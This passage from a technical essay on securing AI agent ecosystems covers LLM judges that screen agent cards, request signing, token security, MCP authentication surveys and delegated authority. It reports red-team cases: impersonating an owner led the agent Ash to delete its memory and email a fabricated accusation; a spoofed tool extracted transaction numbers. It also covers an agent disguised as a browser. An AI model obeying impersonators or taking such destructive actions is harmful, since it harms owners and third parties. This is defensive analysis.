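Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models as judges on three sets of cards. The results cover only the judge, without the fixed rules.

The first set was the 310 real cards, with any suspicious or malicious verdict counted as an alarm. The second set contained 60 of the benign cards, unaltered, and ten manipulated copies of each, one for every type of attack, for a total of 600 manipulated cards. For the third set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 260 manipulated cards from scratch, at three levels of disguise and three levels of attacker skill.

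Recall is the share of bad cards that the judge catches. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cards that it wrongly flags.

| Judge | Altered cards: recall | Altered set: false positives | Synthetic cards: recall | Real cards: recall | Real cards: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% | 100.0% | 28.4% |
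| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% | 100.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% | 85.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% | 96.4% | 44.0% |
| Phi-4 | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% | 100.0% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

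The study's two headline results are 97.0% recall on altered cards and 25.8% to 92.3% on synthetic ones. Much of the gap arises because the first figure is the best judge's score and the second is the range across all nine judges. On altered cards, the nine judges ranged from 33.7% to 97.0%, nearly as wide a spread as on synthetic cards. Recall therefore depends far more on which judge is used than on which test.

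The tests differ in difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 97.0% on the altered cards but 92.3% on the synthetic ones. It did worse on particular types of attack, falling from 100% to 86% on ranking manipulation and from 97% to 67% on metadata gaps, although the synthetic set has only 15 metadata-gap cards. The synthetic set's different mix of attacks doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-5.5 would have scored about 97.5% on that mix if it had caught each type as often as it did among the altered cards.

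The synthetic set also contains no benign cards, so a judge that called every card malicious would score 100% on it. Scores on this set mean little without a false-positive rate from another set with benign cards.

The 1.7% false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it represents one wrongly flagged card out of 60. With so few cards, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%. The 60 originals also seem to have been unusually easy to judge. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 3 of them, but it flagged 73 of the 282 benign cards they came from, so a random sample of 60 should have included about 16 that it flagged. All nine judges had lower false-positive rates on the sample than on the full set. GPT-5.5's 5.0% on all the benign cards is therefore a better estimate of the rate a client would see.

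### How many alarms would be true

A checker with high recall can still produce mostly false alarms if few cards are malicious. Suppose a directory lists 10,000 cards, of which 100 (1%) are malicious. At 97.0% recall, the judge catches 97 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1.7%, it also flags about 168 of the 9,900 benign cards. Only 97 of the roughly 265 alarms, or 37%, are true.

If p is the share of malicious cards, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

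share of alarms that are true = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

| Assumed share of malicious cards | True alarms at 97.0% recall, 1.7% false positives | True alarms at 89.3% recall, 5.0% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 37% | 15% |
| 10% | 86% | 66% |

The survey gives one real case to compare with the formula. Of the 310 cards, 28 (9%) were suspicious or malicious. With the rates from the altered cards, the formula predicts that 85% of alarms would be correct. GPT-5.5 raised 39 alarms, and 25 of them (64%) were correct.

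An approval is more informative for the client. In the example with 10,000 cards, the judge approves about 9,735, of which three are malicious, so the share of malicious cards falls from one in 100 to about one in 3,200. A false alarm does the traveller little harm if another seller offers the same flight, so the assistant can skip flagged cards. But an honest seller might lose all its automated business because of a false alarm. A directory that removes flagged cards should therefore have a person review them and give sellers a way to appeal.

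This arithmetic holds only if attackers don't adapt to the checker. An attacker with access to the same judge model could revise a card until it passed, and recall on such cards might be much lower than 97.0%. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for future work.

### A checking procedure

The traveller's assistant could check a seller in six steps, each of which has a known gap:

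1. Fetch the card from the seller's own domain, even if a directory supplied a copy, and save it with its hash. If the hash changes, even under the same version number, or the seller offers an extended card after login, repeat the checks. This misses changes to the agent that leave the card untouched.
2. Reject a card that lacks required fields, and check whether the addresses for tasks belong to the seller's domain. Many honest companies host their agents elsewhere, so an unfamiliar address calls for a closer look but doesn't prove fraud.
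3. Verify the signature with a key from the client's own store or another independent source. For an unknown seller there may be no such source. Since signatures are optional, the assistant also can't treat every unsigned card as false.
4. Remove text that the choice doesn't require, apply fixed rules to the rest, and have an isolated judge read exactly what the main model will read. This misses well-disguised attacks and plausible lies.
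5. Compare sellers on facts such as price, route and refund terms, in random order. The model that compares them should have no tools and no access to the traveller's passport or payment details. A2A has no standard fields for these facts, so the assistant may have to request them from each seller, and a seller can lie in a structured field as easily as in a paragraph.
6. Test the chosen seller before trusting it. The assistant can ask for a quote without revealing who is travelling, then confirm with the airline that the flight and fare exist. A patient swindler may answer honestly until someone tries to pay.

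Many agents now stop checking once they have made a choice. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) studies the add-on skills that agents install and notes that a selected skill runs with little further scrutiny of why the agent selected it. The sixth step is meant to prevent this, but it adds delay and an extra exchange with the seller. Its value is also uncertain, because Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured how well judges spot bad cards but did not measure how many attacks would succeed against a working client that used those judges.

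## Verify who is sending each request

The airline has the opposite problem from the traveller's assistant, because it must verify a caller it did not choose. When its booking agent receives a request to hold a seat or cancel a flight, apparently from a well-known assistant, the airline has a fraction of a second to decide whether the request is genuine. It also has to check every later request, because a thief who obtains a credential can send requests after a legitimate login.

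### Names, browser labels and network addresses

Names are weak evidence of who sent a request because senders choose their own. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026), twenty researchers probed and attacked a group of AI agents for two weeks. The agents ran continuously and had their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and permission to run commands on their machines.

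One agent, Ash, had an owner called Chris. A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked Ash for privileged actions. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent Discord user ID still belonged to the researcher, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange there and took the name as proof of identity. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and the researcher was able to rename it and reassign administrative access. In a later test, a researcher used the same method to make Ash email all its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named person.

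Several researchers had posed as the owner and failed before one succeeded, and Shapira and colleagues report no success rate. But the attack needed no technical skill, and the information needed to stop it was available in both channels. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions so that it can compare IDs wherever a message arrives. Comparing them in ordinary code before the model reads the message would be safer, because an attacker's message might cause the model to skip the check.

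The web's equivalent of a display name is the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself. Any program can copy another's string. Srinivasan (2026) points out in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that a scraper can call itself Chrome or Googlebot. Honest agents may also send a misleading string. Meunier and Major (2026) write in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent running inside an ordinary browser may present itself as that browser so that pages display properly.

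A network address is harder to fake, because the site sends its reply there. But many agents run on rented cloud machines. The cloud company publishes the machine's address as its own and the agent's operator publishes it too, but little connects the operator's claim to whoever is renting the machine. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) adds that cloud customers share addresses and cloud companies reassign them, so a list of approved addresses soon goes out of date. If the assistant works inside the traveller's browser, the airline sees only the address of the traveller's home network.

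### A signed web request, step by step

HTTP Message Signatures, a standard published in February 2024, lets a program sign parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is a set of rules for using these signatures to identify bots and agents. Suppose the assistant's maker owns assistant.example and the assistant wants a fare from the airline. Under the draft by Meunier and Major, the exchange works like this:

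1. The maker creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed path on assistant.example.
2. The assistant lists the parts of the request it will sign. These must include the airline's domain or the full web address of the request, along with the location of the maker's key.
3. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time, a hash that identifies the key, and the tag "web-bot-auth", which separates these signatures from those made for other purposes.
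4. It signs all of this with the private key. The request carries three extra headers, which are lines of data sent ahead of the content. They hold the signature, the list of what it covers and the location of the key.
5. The airline looks for the key in its cache. If it has never dealt with assistant.example, it fetches the key file from there over an encrypted connection.
6. The airline rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature.

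If K is the key, s the signature and t the current time, the airline accepts the request when:

verify(K, signed text, s) = true, created ≤ t < expires, and K came from the location named in the request.

The draft's last condition, that sites look up each key together with the location it came from, prevents an easy mistake. Suppose the airline keeps every key it has fetched in one list and finds them by hash alone. A swindler whose key is already on the list could sign a request with it and name assistant.example as the sender. The signature would match, and the airline would attribute the request to the assistant's maker. The maker could not notice or stop this, because the airline would never fetch the maker's file.

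The two sides need no contract or earlier dealings. The maker can also replace its key without losing its reputation with the airline, because the airline recognises the location, not the key.

### Preventing replay

Someone who obtains a signed request can send it again, and the signature will still match. Encryption hides requests as they travel between machines, but copies may remain in logs or on servers that pass them along.

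An expiry time limits how long a copied request can be reused. The draft recommends 24 hours at most, and its sample request is valid for just over three. Cloudflare, which checks signatures for the many sites behind its network, recommends about a minute. According to Rijo, this is because Cloudflare does not check whether it has seen a request before.

What a thief can do with a copied signature depends on which parts of the request the assistant signed. If it signed only the airline's domain, the signature will work on any other request to that domain until it expires, so a thief could move it from a fare enquiry to a cancellation. The assistant can prevent this by also signing the method (whether the request reads or submits something), the path and the query. To protect the body of the request, which might name the passenger and the flight, it must add a hash of the body and sign that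 too. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only read pages and have no body, but an airline should require it for bookings.

A thief could still resend an unaltered booking and buy a second ticket. To stop this, the assistant can include a nonce, a value it uses only once, and the airline can reject any nonce it has already seen. The airline needs to store each nonce only until the signature expires, so short expiry times keep the list of stored nonces small. The draft does not require nonces, but a site can ask for one when it refuses a request.

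### What a valid signature leaves unknown

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that location signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A scammer can publish a key on their own domain, sign every request correctly and move to a new domain when sites block the old one. The protocol is meant to let honest agents identify themselves to sites.

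One signature may also cover many users. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs all its browser traffic with one key, so sites cannot block its agents individually. Amazon plans to give customers their own keys. The signature also does not prove what the traveller allowed the agent to do. Proving that requires a separate delegation system.

### Standardisation and adoption

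Web Bot Auth is still a draft, although large companies already use it. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and added it to its verified bots programme that July. The IETF's working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the history of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (IETF, 2026). The draft is intended to become a standard, but its details may change.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Visa and Mastercard have built agent payment systems that use the same kind of signature. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes a service like Cloudflare's, in which Akamai verifies the signature and each customer decides whether to allow, delay or block the caller. An airline that already uses Akamai or Cloudflare may therefore get signature checks without writing code.

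Other companies have only just begun signing requests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it, and that few carry a signature yet. Google signs only some requests from its Google-Agent. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*, Google advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses, user-agent strings and reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name behind an address.

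The airline can therefore use a signature to recognise a caller, but it cannot assume that every unsigned request comes from an impostor. Until the main agents sign all their requests, an attacker can avoid the signature check by sending an unsigned request with Google's user-agent string, and the airline will have to check the address instead.

### API keys, mutual certificates and key-bound tokens

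Web Bot Auth competes with several older ways to verify a caller:

| Method | What the caller presents | What a thief needs | Use between strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The same secret with every request | A copy of the key | Poor, because each site must issue a key first |
| Ordinary access token | A token that expires | A copy of the token | Needs an issuer that the site trusts |
| Mutual certificates | A certificate, and proof of its private key when the connection opens | The private key | Needs an issuer that the site trusts |
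| Signed request | A signature on chosen parts of the request | The private key, or a copy of the request to replay | Good, because the site can fetch the public key |
| Key-bound token | A token and proof of a private key | Both the token and the private key | Needs an issuer that the site trusts |

API keys work well for a small number of known partners. An agent that visits any site on the web would have to agree on a secret with each site. Meunier and Major point out that secrets become harder to replace and less secure as more parties hold them.

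With mutual certificates, the client and the site each present a certificate when they connect. This gives strong protection between two companies that have exchanged root keys. But many sites sit behind a proxy, a server that ends the caller's encrypted connection and opens another to the site. The site then has to trust the proxy's report of who called. A signature is part of the request itself, so the site can still check it after the proxy forwards the request. An IETF draft on signing requests between workloads gives this as a reason to sign, because proxies and load balancers often end the encrypted connection before it reaches the site.

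OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing access tokens, but a thief can usually use a stolen token. Key-bound tokens address this by requiring the sender to hold a private key. The assistant first proves to the issuer that it holds the key, and the issuer writes a hash of the matching public key into the token. With each request, the assistant sends the token and a signature made with the private key. The airline checks that the signature comes from the key whose hash is in the token, so a thief who finds the token in a log cannot produce a valid signature.

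OAuth already has standard ways to do this, including DPoP. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, so a site could use similar code to check both the agent and its token. The IETF has not endorsed this draft.

Binding does not help if an attacker controls the assistant, because the attacker can have it sign requests without copying the key. Prompt injection may be enough to make the assistant do this.

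### NIST's final guidance on tokens

Attackers can also forge tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers stole a commercial signing key, used it to forge tokens for US government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Key-bound tokens would not have stopped them, because anyone with the issuer's signing key can issue a token bound to their own key.

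NIST (2026) published its final guidelines on token misuse on 15 September, together with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. They cover both the issuers that sign tokens and the services that accept them. As Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, explains, a service should check four things, here applied to the airline:

- **Signing key.** The issuer must be allowed to use this key for this kind of account. A commercial key should not open a government mailbox.
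- **Issuer.** The token must come from a login service that the airline trusts.
- **Audience.** The token must name the airline as the service it is for. Otherwise, a hotel that received a token from the traveller's assistant could use it to change the flight.
- **Validity.** The token must be within its stated period.

Under the CISA and NIST guidelines, tokens last one hour, the audience field is mandatory and organisations should keep tokens out of logs, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*. The voluntary guidelines cover the signed tokens that AI agents use, but not the wider risks of agents. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that NIST received nearly 250 comments on the December 2025 draft and responded by making the advice on protecting keys less prescriptive and more focused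 on results.

An attacker with a stolen token can still cancel many bookings in an hour, so short lifetimes do not replace key binding. The guidance is also written for cloud systems with signed tokens. Systems that rely on other credentials, including the many agent services that still use plain API keys, fall outside its main scope.

### How many MCP servers check their callers

Two studies from 2026 measured how MCP servers on the public internet verify callers. Both finished before the MCP release of 28 July tightened the login rules.

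In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They found 28,715 possible MCP servers and sent each one MCP's opening message, and 7,973 responded correctly. They manually checked 100 of these and found one that was not an MCP server.

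In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) used eleven sources, including code-hosting sites, certificate records and MCP directories. Four scans between 15 and 24 July confirmed 640 different servers, and Padilla tested the security of 414 of them.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed servers | 7,973 | 640 |
| No credential needed | 3,233 (40.6%) | 106 of 464 in the third scan (22.8%) |
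| No OAuth | 5,545 (69.5%) | 380 of 414 audited (91.8%) |
| Tested in depth | 119 servers with OAuth | 414 servers |
| Problems confirmed | 325 flaws in logins | 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds |

Padilla's figure of 380 for "authentication deficiencies" is the number of audited servers without OAuth, not the number of findings. It includes servers that require an API key or a fixed token, so Padilla's later description of 91.8% as the rate of "unauthenticated servers" is wrong on the paper's own definitions. The 106 servers in the third scan that let anyone use their tools are a better measure of unprotected servers, although Padilla also found that some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess.

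Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant to keep internal, exposed more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

#### Flaws in servers that do check

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. The most common involved dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar program register itself with a server and specify the address where the server should send login codes. On 114 of the servers, anyone could register any address. An attacker could register their own address, trick a user into approving a login, and receive the code that gives access to the user's account.

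Two other flaws made this kind of theft easier. In 81 servers, a client could skip or weaken PKCE, a safeguard in which the client commits to a one-time secret before login and reveals it when it redeems the code. A thief who lacks the secret cannot redeem a stolen code. In 72 servers, the approval page did not show the return address to which the code would be sent. Zhou and colleagues recommend restricting return addresses, enforcing PKCE on the server, and always showing the return address to the user.

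Their total of 325 flaws is slightly uncertain because their counts for the nine types add up to 335, and they do not explain the difference. Even if all ten extra flaws were registration flaws, 104 of the 119 servers would still have had that flaw.

#### Sampling bias

The claim that every tested server had a flaw is based on an unusual group of 119 servers, about 5% of the 2,428 with OAuth. Zhou and colleagues considered only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, the feature with the most common flaw, because they could not automate tests on the others. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 that turned out to need no login, 573 they could not test and 7 that behaved abnormally. The 573 included 316 servers behind strict company access controls, and those servers were probably better protected than average.

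Padilla's sample also leans towards weak servers. The audit left out servers that rejected every test message, and according to the ethics section, Padilla tested only servers that required no authentication. That conflicts with the report that some audited servers used tokens and OAuth, so it is unclear how Padilla chose the 414. If the audit did favour open servers, one would expect a high share without OAuth.

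Neither study covers servers on private networks or on users' own computers. Servers also come and go quickly, so the sample changes from one scan to the next. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. This turnover is another reason not to identify a service by its network address.

#### Why A2A may differ

These percentages may not hold for A2A, which requires providers to authenticate every request unless the Agent Card declares that no login is needed. MCP began with programs on one computer, where the operating system provided the protection. It added OAuth rules in March 2025, but many developers may have kept their earlier habits. The registration flaw also depends on a feature that A2A agents don't have to offer.

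A2A providers can still use OAuth and make the same mistakes. Zhou and colleagues leave this question to future work. Researchers doing a comparable study would have trouble finding enough agents, since so few have public cards. They would also have to test how the agents behave, because a card can declare a login method that the agent does not enforce.

### Whether an agent must identify itself

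A site can check a signature only if the agent sends one. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity concerns an agent that doesn't identify itself. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and includes an agent that can shop on Amazon. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Comet presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

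Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents were not welcome. Amazon sued in November 2025 under a federal law against unauthorised access to computers and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a judge found "strong evidence" that the agent broke the federal law and temporarily barred it from Amazon, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

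The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. It concluded that the user was accessing Amazon, with the agent's help, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The agent can keep shopping on Amazon while the lawsuit returns to the trial court.

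The ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity concerned a temporary ban and depended on how Perplexity's Comet works. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacts Amazon from its maker's own servers. The ruling also did not settle whether agents have a general duty to identify themselves. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that sites now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

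The case for such a duty is that sites need to know when software is acting. Amazon argued that Comet's covert access to customer accounts created security risks. An airline also cannot give an assistant narrower permissions than the traveller's unless it can tell the two apart.

The main argument against requiring agents to identify themselves is that a site can use the label to exclude competitors. Amazon sells advertising shown to its shoppers, and Perplexity says Amazon wants to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" to see it. A user may also have good reasons to delegate to an agent, including a disability that makes the site hard to use. If an agent loses access when it identifies itself, its maker has a strong reason to keep it disguised. A duty to identify would therefore work better if sites also had a duty not to reject an agent merely for being one.

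Such a duty would also be hard to enforce with signatures. Srinivasan argued in January, before the appeal, that signatures could give sites a technical barrier, and that bypassing it would strengthen a claim of unauthorised access. The ruling weakens this argument for agents like Comet, because the court treated the user as the one who accessed the site. Software on a user's own device also cannot reliably protect a long-term secret, as Zhou and colleagues note of MCP clients. If a maker put the same signing key in every copy of its browser, an attacker could extract the key and impersonate any of them.

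In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) expects sites to face both signed agents and agents that look exactly like the customer. Loosemore advises sites to check whatever evidence they receive and to protect important actions with safeguards such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. The airline, for example, would ask the traveller to confirm a cancellation on another device, whoever appears to be making the request. This could also stop a thief who has the traveller's password and isn't using an agent.

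## Pass limited authority from user to agent to agent

After identifying the assistant and the traveller it works for, the airline still has to decide what the assistant may do. The traveller can spend any amount from their own account but wants the assistant to spend at most $400 on one flight.

An assistant that has the traveller's password can ignore that limit. It could book any flight, spend the miles, read old itineraries and change the account's email address, and its access would last until somebody changed the password. A copied login session carries the same risks, though it usually ends sooner. If a second agent has to make the payment, the assistant can only give it all of this access or none. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends delegation instead. The agent proves which permissions the user gave it, and the site can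 still tell the agent and the user apart.

### Access tokens and token exchange

With OAuth, the traveller logs in on the airline's own page and approves the permissions the assistant requests. The airline's authorisation server then issues an access token whose scope lists those permissions. Scopes are often broad labels such as "manage bookings", so a $400 limit needs an extra field that the airline's software can enforce.

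The assistant's maker normally has to register with the airline first, which is impractical for an agent that may visit any site. MCP used to let unfamiliar programs register themselves, and this feature led to the most common flaw that Zhou and colleagues found. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* describes the replacement MCP now recommends. The program uses a web address as its identifier, and the authorisation server fetches the program's details and public keys from that address. The method is still an IETF draft.

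A token for the airline will not work at a separate booking company. Token exchange, an OAuth extension, lets an agent trade one token for another that a different service accepts. King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, describe an exchange between two organisations, which would work like this for the flight:

1. The assistant sends its token and the purpose of its request to a gateway, a server that controls traffic between the organisations.
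2. The gateway asks an authorisation server to exchange the token.
3. The server applies its policy and issues a short-lived token for the booking company, with only the permissions this task needs.
4. The gateway forwards the request with the new token and a record of the traveller and every agent involved so far.
5. The gateway and the booking company check that nobody has revoked the credentials.
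6. They log the transaction.

King and colleagues require credentials to identify both the agent and its principal, so the booking company can tell which assistant is asking and whose money it is spending.

*AIP* (2026), a competing proposal, lists three weaknesses of OAuth for this purpose: organisations must connect their authorisation servers in advance, only the server can narrow a token's scope, and an exchanged token has no record of the original chain. The third is overstated, because a token can list earlier agents in nested "act" fields, as AGNTCY's sample token does. But an issuer can leave these fields out, so a service that needs the chain must require them.

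### Tokens that a holder can narrow

A capability token describes what its holder may do, whereas an identity token describes who someone is. Delegating with an identity token can therefore give an agent more access than its task requires. *CAPMAS* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a user's projects but also gets the user's access to personnel records, because its token lists all the user's roles.

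Macaroons are an early kind of capability token. They use HMAC, a keyed hash that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer starts with a secret, and each restriction adds a link:

sig₀ = HMAC(secret, token number)

sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "price at most $400")

sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "price at most $360")

The token carries its number, the list of restrictions and only the latest signature. An agent with sig₁ can add the $360 limit by computing sig₂, without contacting the issuer. An agent that receives only sig₂ cannot compute sig₁ from it, so it can add restrictions but not remove any. To check the token, the issuer recomputes the whole chain of signatures from its secret.

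Any service that checks macaroons therefore needs the secret or help from someone who has it. This is fine within one company but awkward between strangers. Biscuit tokens avoid the problem by using public-key signatures. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes them as a series of signed blocks that contain rules in a small logic language and that a service can check without contacting the issuer.

Sharing the secret more widely can remove the protection it was meant to provide. In an experiment in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026), a legitimate go-between that held the shared HMAC key changed the stated authority and produced valid evidence for the change. The paper separately tested a prototype in which four parties processed a simulated healthcare claim. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks. The remaining attack showed that it did not check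 whether the authority narrowed in meaning from one agent to the next.

*AgentCap* (2026) gives an exact rule for narrowing. An agent may derive a child token from a parent only if:

- the action and the resource are the same
- the child's budget, counted in calls, is no larger
- the child expires no later
- the child allows fewer further hand-offs

Every chain eventually ends because each hand-off reduces the number still permitted. But the rule has no price limit, and it requires the action to stay the same, so an agent cannot reduce "book and pay" to "pay". The flight booking needs a slightly richer version of the rule.

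### The flight booking in three grants

Suppose the traveller keeps a card with a payment service, which also has the traveller's public key. On Monday the traveller signs a grant that lets the assistant buy one ticket from San Francisco to New York for at most $400, by 18:00 on Wednesday. On Tuesday morning the assistant finds a fare of $345. It gives the booking agent a narrower grant with a limit of $360, in case the fare changes. The booking agent then sends the payment service a grant for the exact charge.

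| | Traveller to assistant | Assistant to booking agent | Booking agent to payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Search, reserve, pay | Reserve, pay | Pay |
| Purchase | One ticket to New York, next weekend | One ticket on a particular Saturday flight | One charge for that reservation |
| Price limit | $400 | $360 | $345 |
| Deadline | Wednesday 18:00 | Tuesday 12:00 | Tuesday 11:10 |
| Further hand-offs | 2 | 1 | 0 |
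| Signed by | Traveller | Assistant | Booking agent |

Each grant includes the public key of the next holder and a hash of the grant before it. The payment service receives all three, checks the signatures and allows only what every grant allows:

effective authority = grant 1 ∩ grant 2 ∩ grant 3 ∩ the payment service's own rules

The price limit is therefore $345, the smallest of $400, $360 and $345. The deadline is the earliest of the three, and "pay" is the only action in all three lists.

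Now suppose the booking agent tries to charge $390 and writes that figure in its own grant. The payment service computes min($400, $360, $390) = $360 and refuses the charge. The traveller would have allowed $390, but the assistant passed on only $360. The booking agent can't avoid the $360 limit by removing the assistant's grant and attaching its own directly to the traveller's, because the traveller's grant allows only the assistant's key to extend it.

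Comparing limits does not prevent repeated charges. If the booking agent submits the $345 charge twice, each request is within every limit. The assistant could also authorize two booking agents to spend $360 each, and both chains would be valid even though they total $720. The payment service must therefore track how much agents have already spent from the traveller's original grant. In AgentCap, a gateway checks the remaining budget before each action, because a signed token cannot record how often it has been used. If the two booking agents used different payment services with no shared record, neither service would detect the overspending.

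Some limits are also harder to compare than prices. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal that uses a holiday booking as its example, notes that whether one grant narrows another depends on the subject matter. Any program can tell that $360 is less than $400, but it needs travel data to know whether a flight to Newark, across the river in New Jersey, counts as a flight to New York.

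### The confused deputy

Suppose the airline's booking agent is allowed to cancel any reservation, because it serves every customer. A stranger logs in under their own name and asks it to cancel the traveller's flight. The agent confirms that it has permission to cancel and does so. No one has stolen a credential or faked an identity. The agent is a confused deputy, because it used its own authority when it should have used the stranger's.

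To prevent this, the airline's reservation system should require evidence that the requester has authority over that booking, such as a grant from the traveller, as well as the agent's login. The stranger has no such grant, so the system rejects the request even if the agent's model has accepted it.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a more elaborate case on a test platform where competing shops, shopping agents and a payment credentials service shared a set of tools. A dishonest shop ran a tool with almost the same name as the official price-quote tool. Some shopping agents called it by mistake and revealed live transaction numbers. The shop then used one of these numbers to request operations reserved for other parties. The credentials service complied because the request arrived over a legitimate merchant's connection and nothing in the request established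 the caller's role. The paper recommends tying each tool name to one server and requiring every call to include a signature covering the caller's identity, role and transaction number.

### What A2A requires and what it leaves open

A2A 1.0 requires a provider to check authorisation on every operation. A client that lists tasks must see only those it may access, and the provider must check access before revealing whether a task exists. But each provider sets its own authorisation boundaries, which helps explain why Lotfi and colleagues found unprotected contexts in the protocol despite this rule.

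An A2A agent can pause a task to ask for authorisation, but according to AGNTCY, the specification's current draft expressly leaves open what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. An Agent Card can list the permissions each skill requires, but requests have no field for the skill the client wants, so the provider has to work it out from ordinary text. The request therefore contains nothing definite to check against a rule such as "this client may quote fares but not issue tickets".

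AGNTCY's task-based access control solves part of this problem. An administrator lists an agent's tools and marks each as allowed, denied or needing approval. The system checks these rules at every call, so a rule change takes effect immediately instead of when a token expires. If a tool needs approval, the system notifies a person of the caller, the recipient and the tool, and waits briefly for an answer.

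These rules give an agent the same standing permission for every task. An assistant that may call "pay" for one traveller's flight may also call it an hour later for something else. AGNTCY wants to add a token that is valid for a single task. Its sample token contains the user, the chain of agents, the task number, the permitted action and resource, an expiry time and a hash of the holder's key. AGNTCY does not issue such tokens yet, and they will not cover the traveller's overall goal. A person can judge whether a charge fits "get me to New York cheaply", but a payment service can enforce only the action, resource and task in the token.

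AGNTCY also suggests an A2A extension in which the client names the operation it wants. A client could lie in this field, so the provider must use it only to narrow the client's existing permissions. If the client declares a fare enquiry but requests a ticket in its message, the provider should refuse or ask for authorisation.

#### Eon's experience

Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A does not carry the original requester's identity along a chain of agents. Eon, a cloud data company, ran into this with Buzz, an assistant that passes employees' questions to specialist agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (August 2026) reports that the right answer can depend on who asks, for example because teams and regions can define "active customer" differently. When a question reached an agent on another system without the asker's identity, the agent answered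 as a generic service account.

Eon now puts the application, user and session into A2A's context identifier, and the receiving agent extracts them. That agent reads the data catalogue with the user's token, so the user's access limits still apply. Using the identifier this way works because Eon controls both agents. Eon still runs A2A version 0.3, and version 1.0 advises clients against choosing context identifiers unless they know how the server will handle them. On an open network, a stranger's agent could write any name in the identifier, so the name would need to be verified with a signature or a token like the one Eon uses for the catalogue.

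### InterSAGE and two Internet-Drafts

*InterSAGE* builds narrowing into an agent's identity credential. The developer declares the most the agent could ever do, the operator selects some of this, and a global registry signs the result. When two agents meet, their session permissions are:

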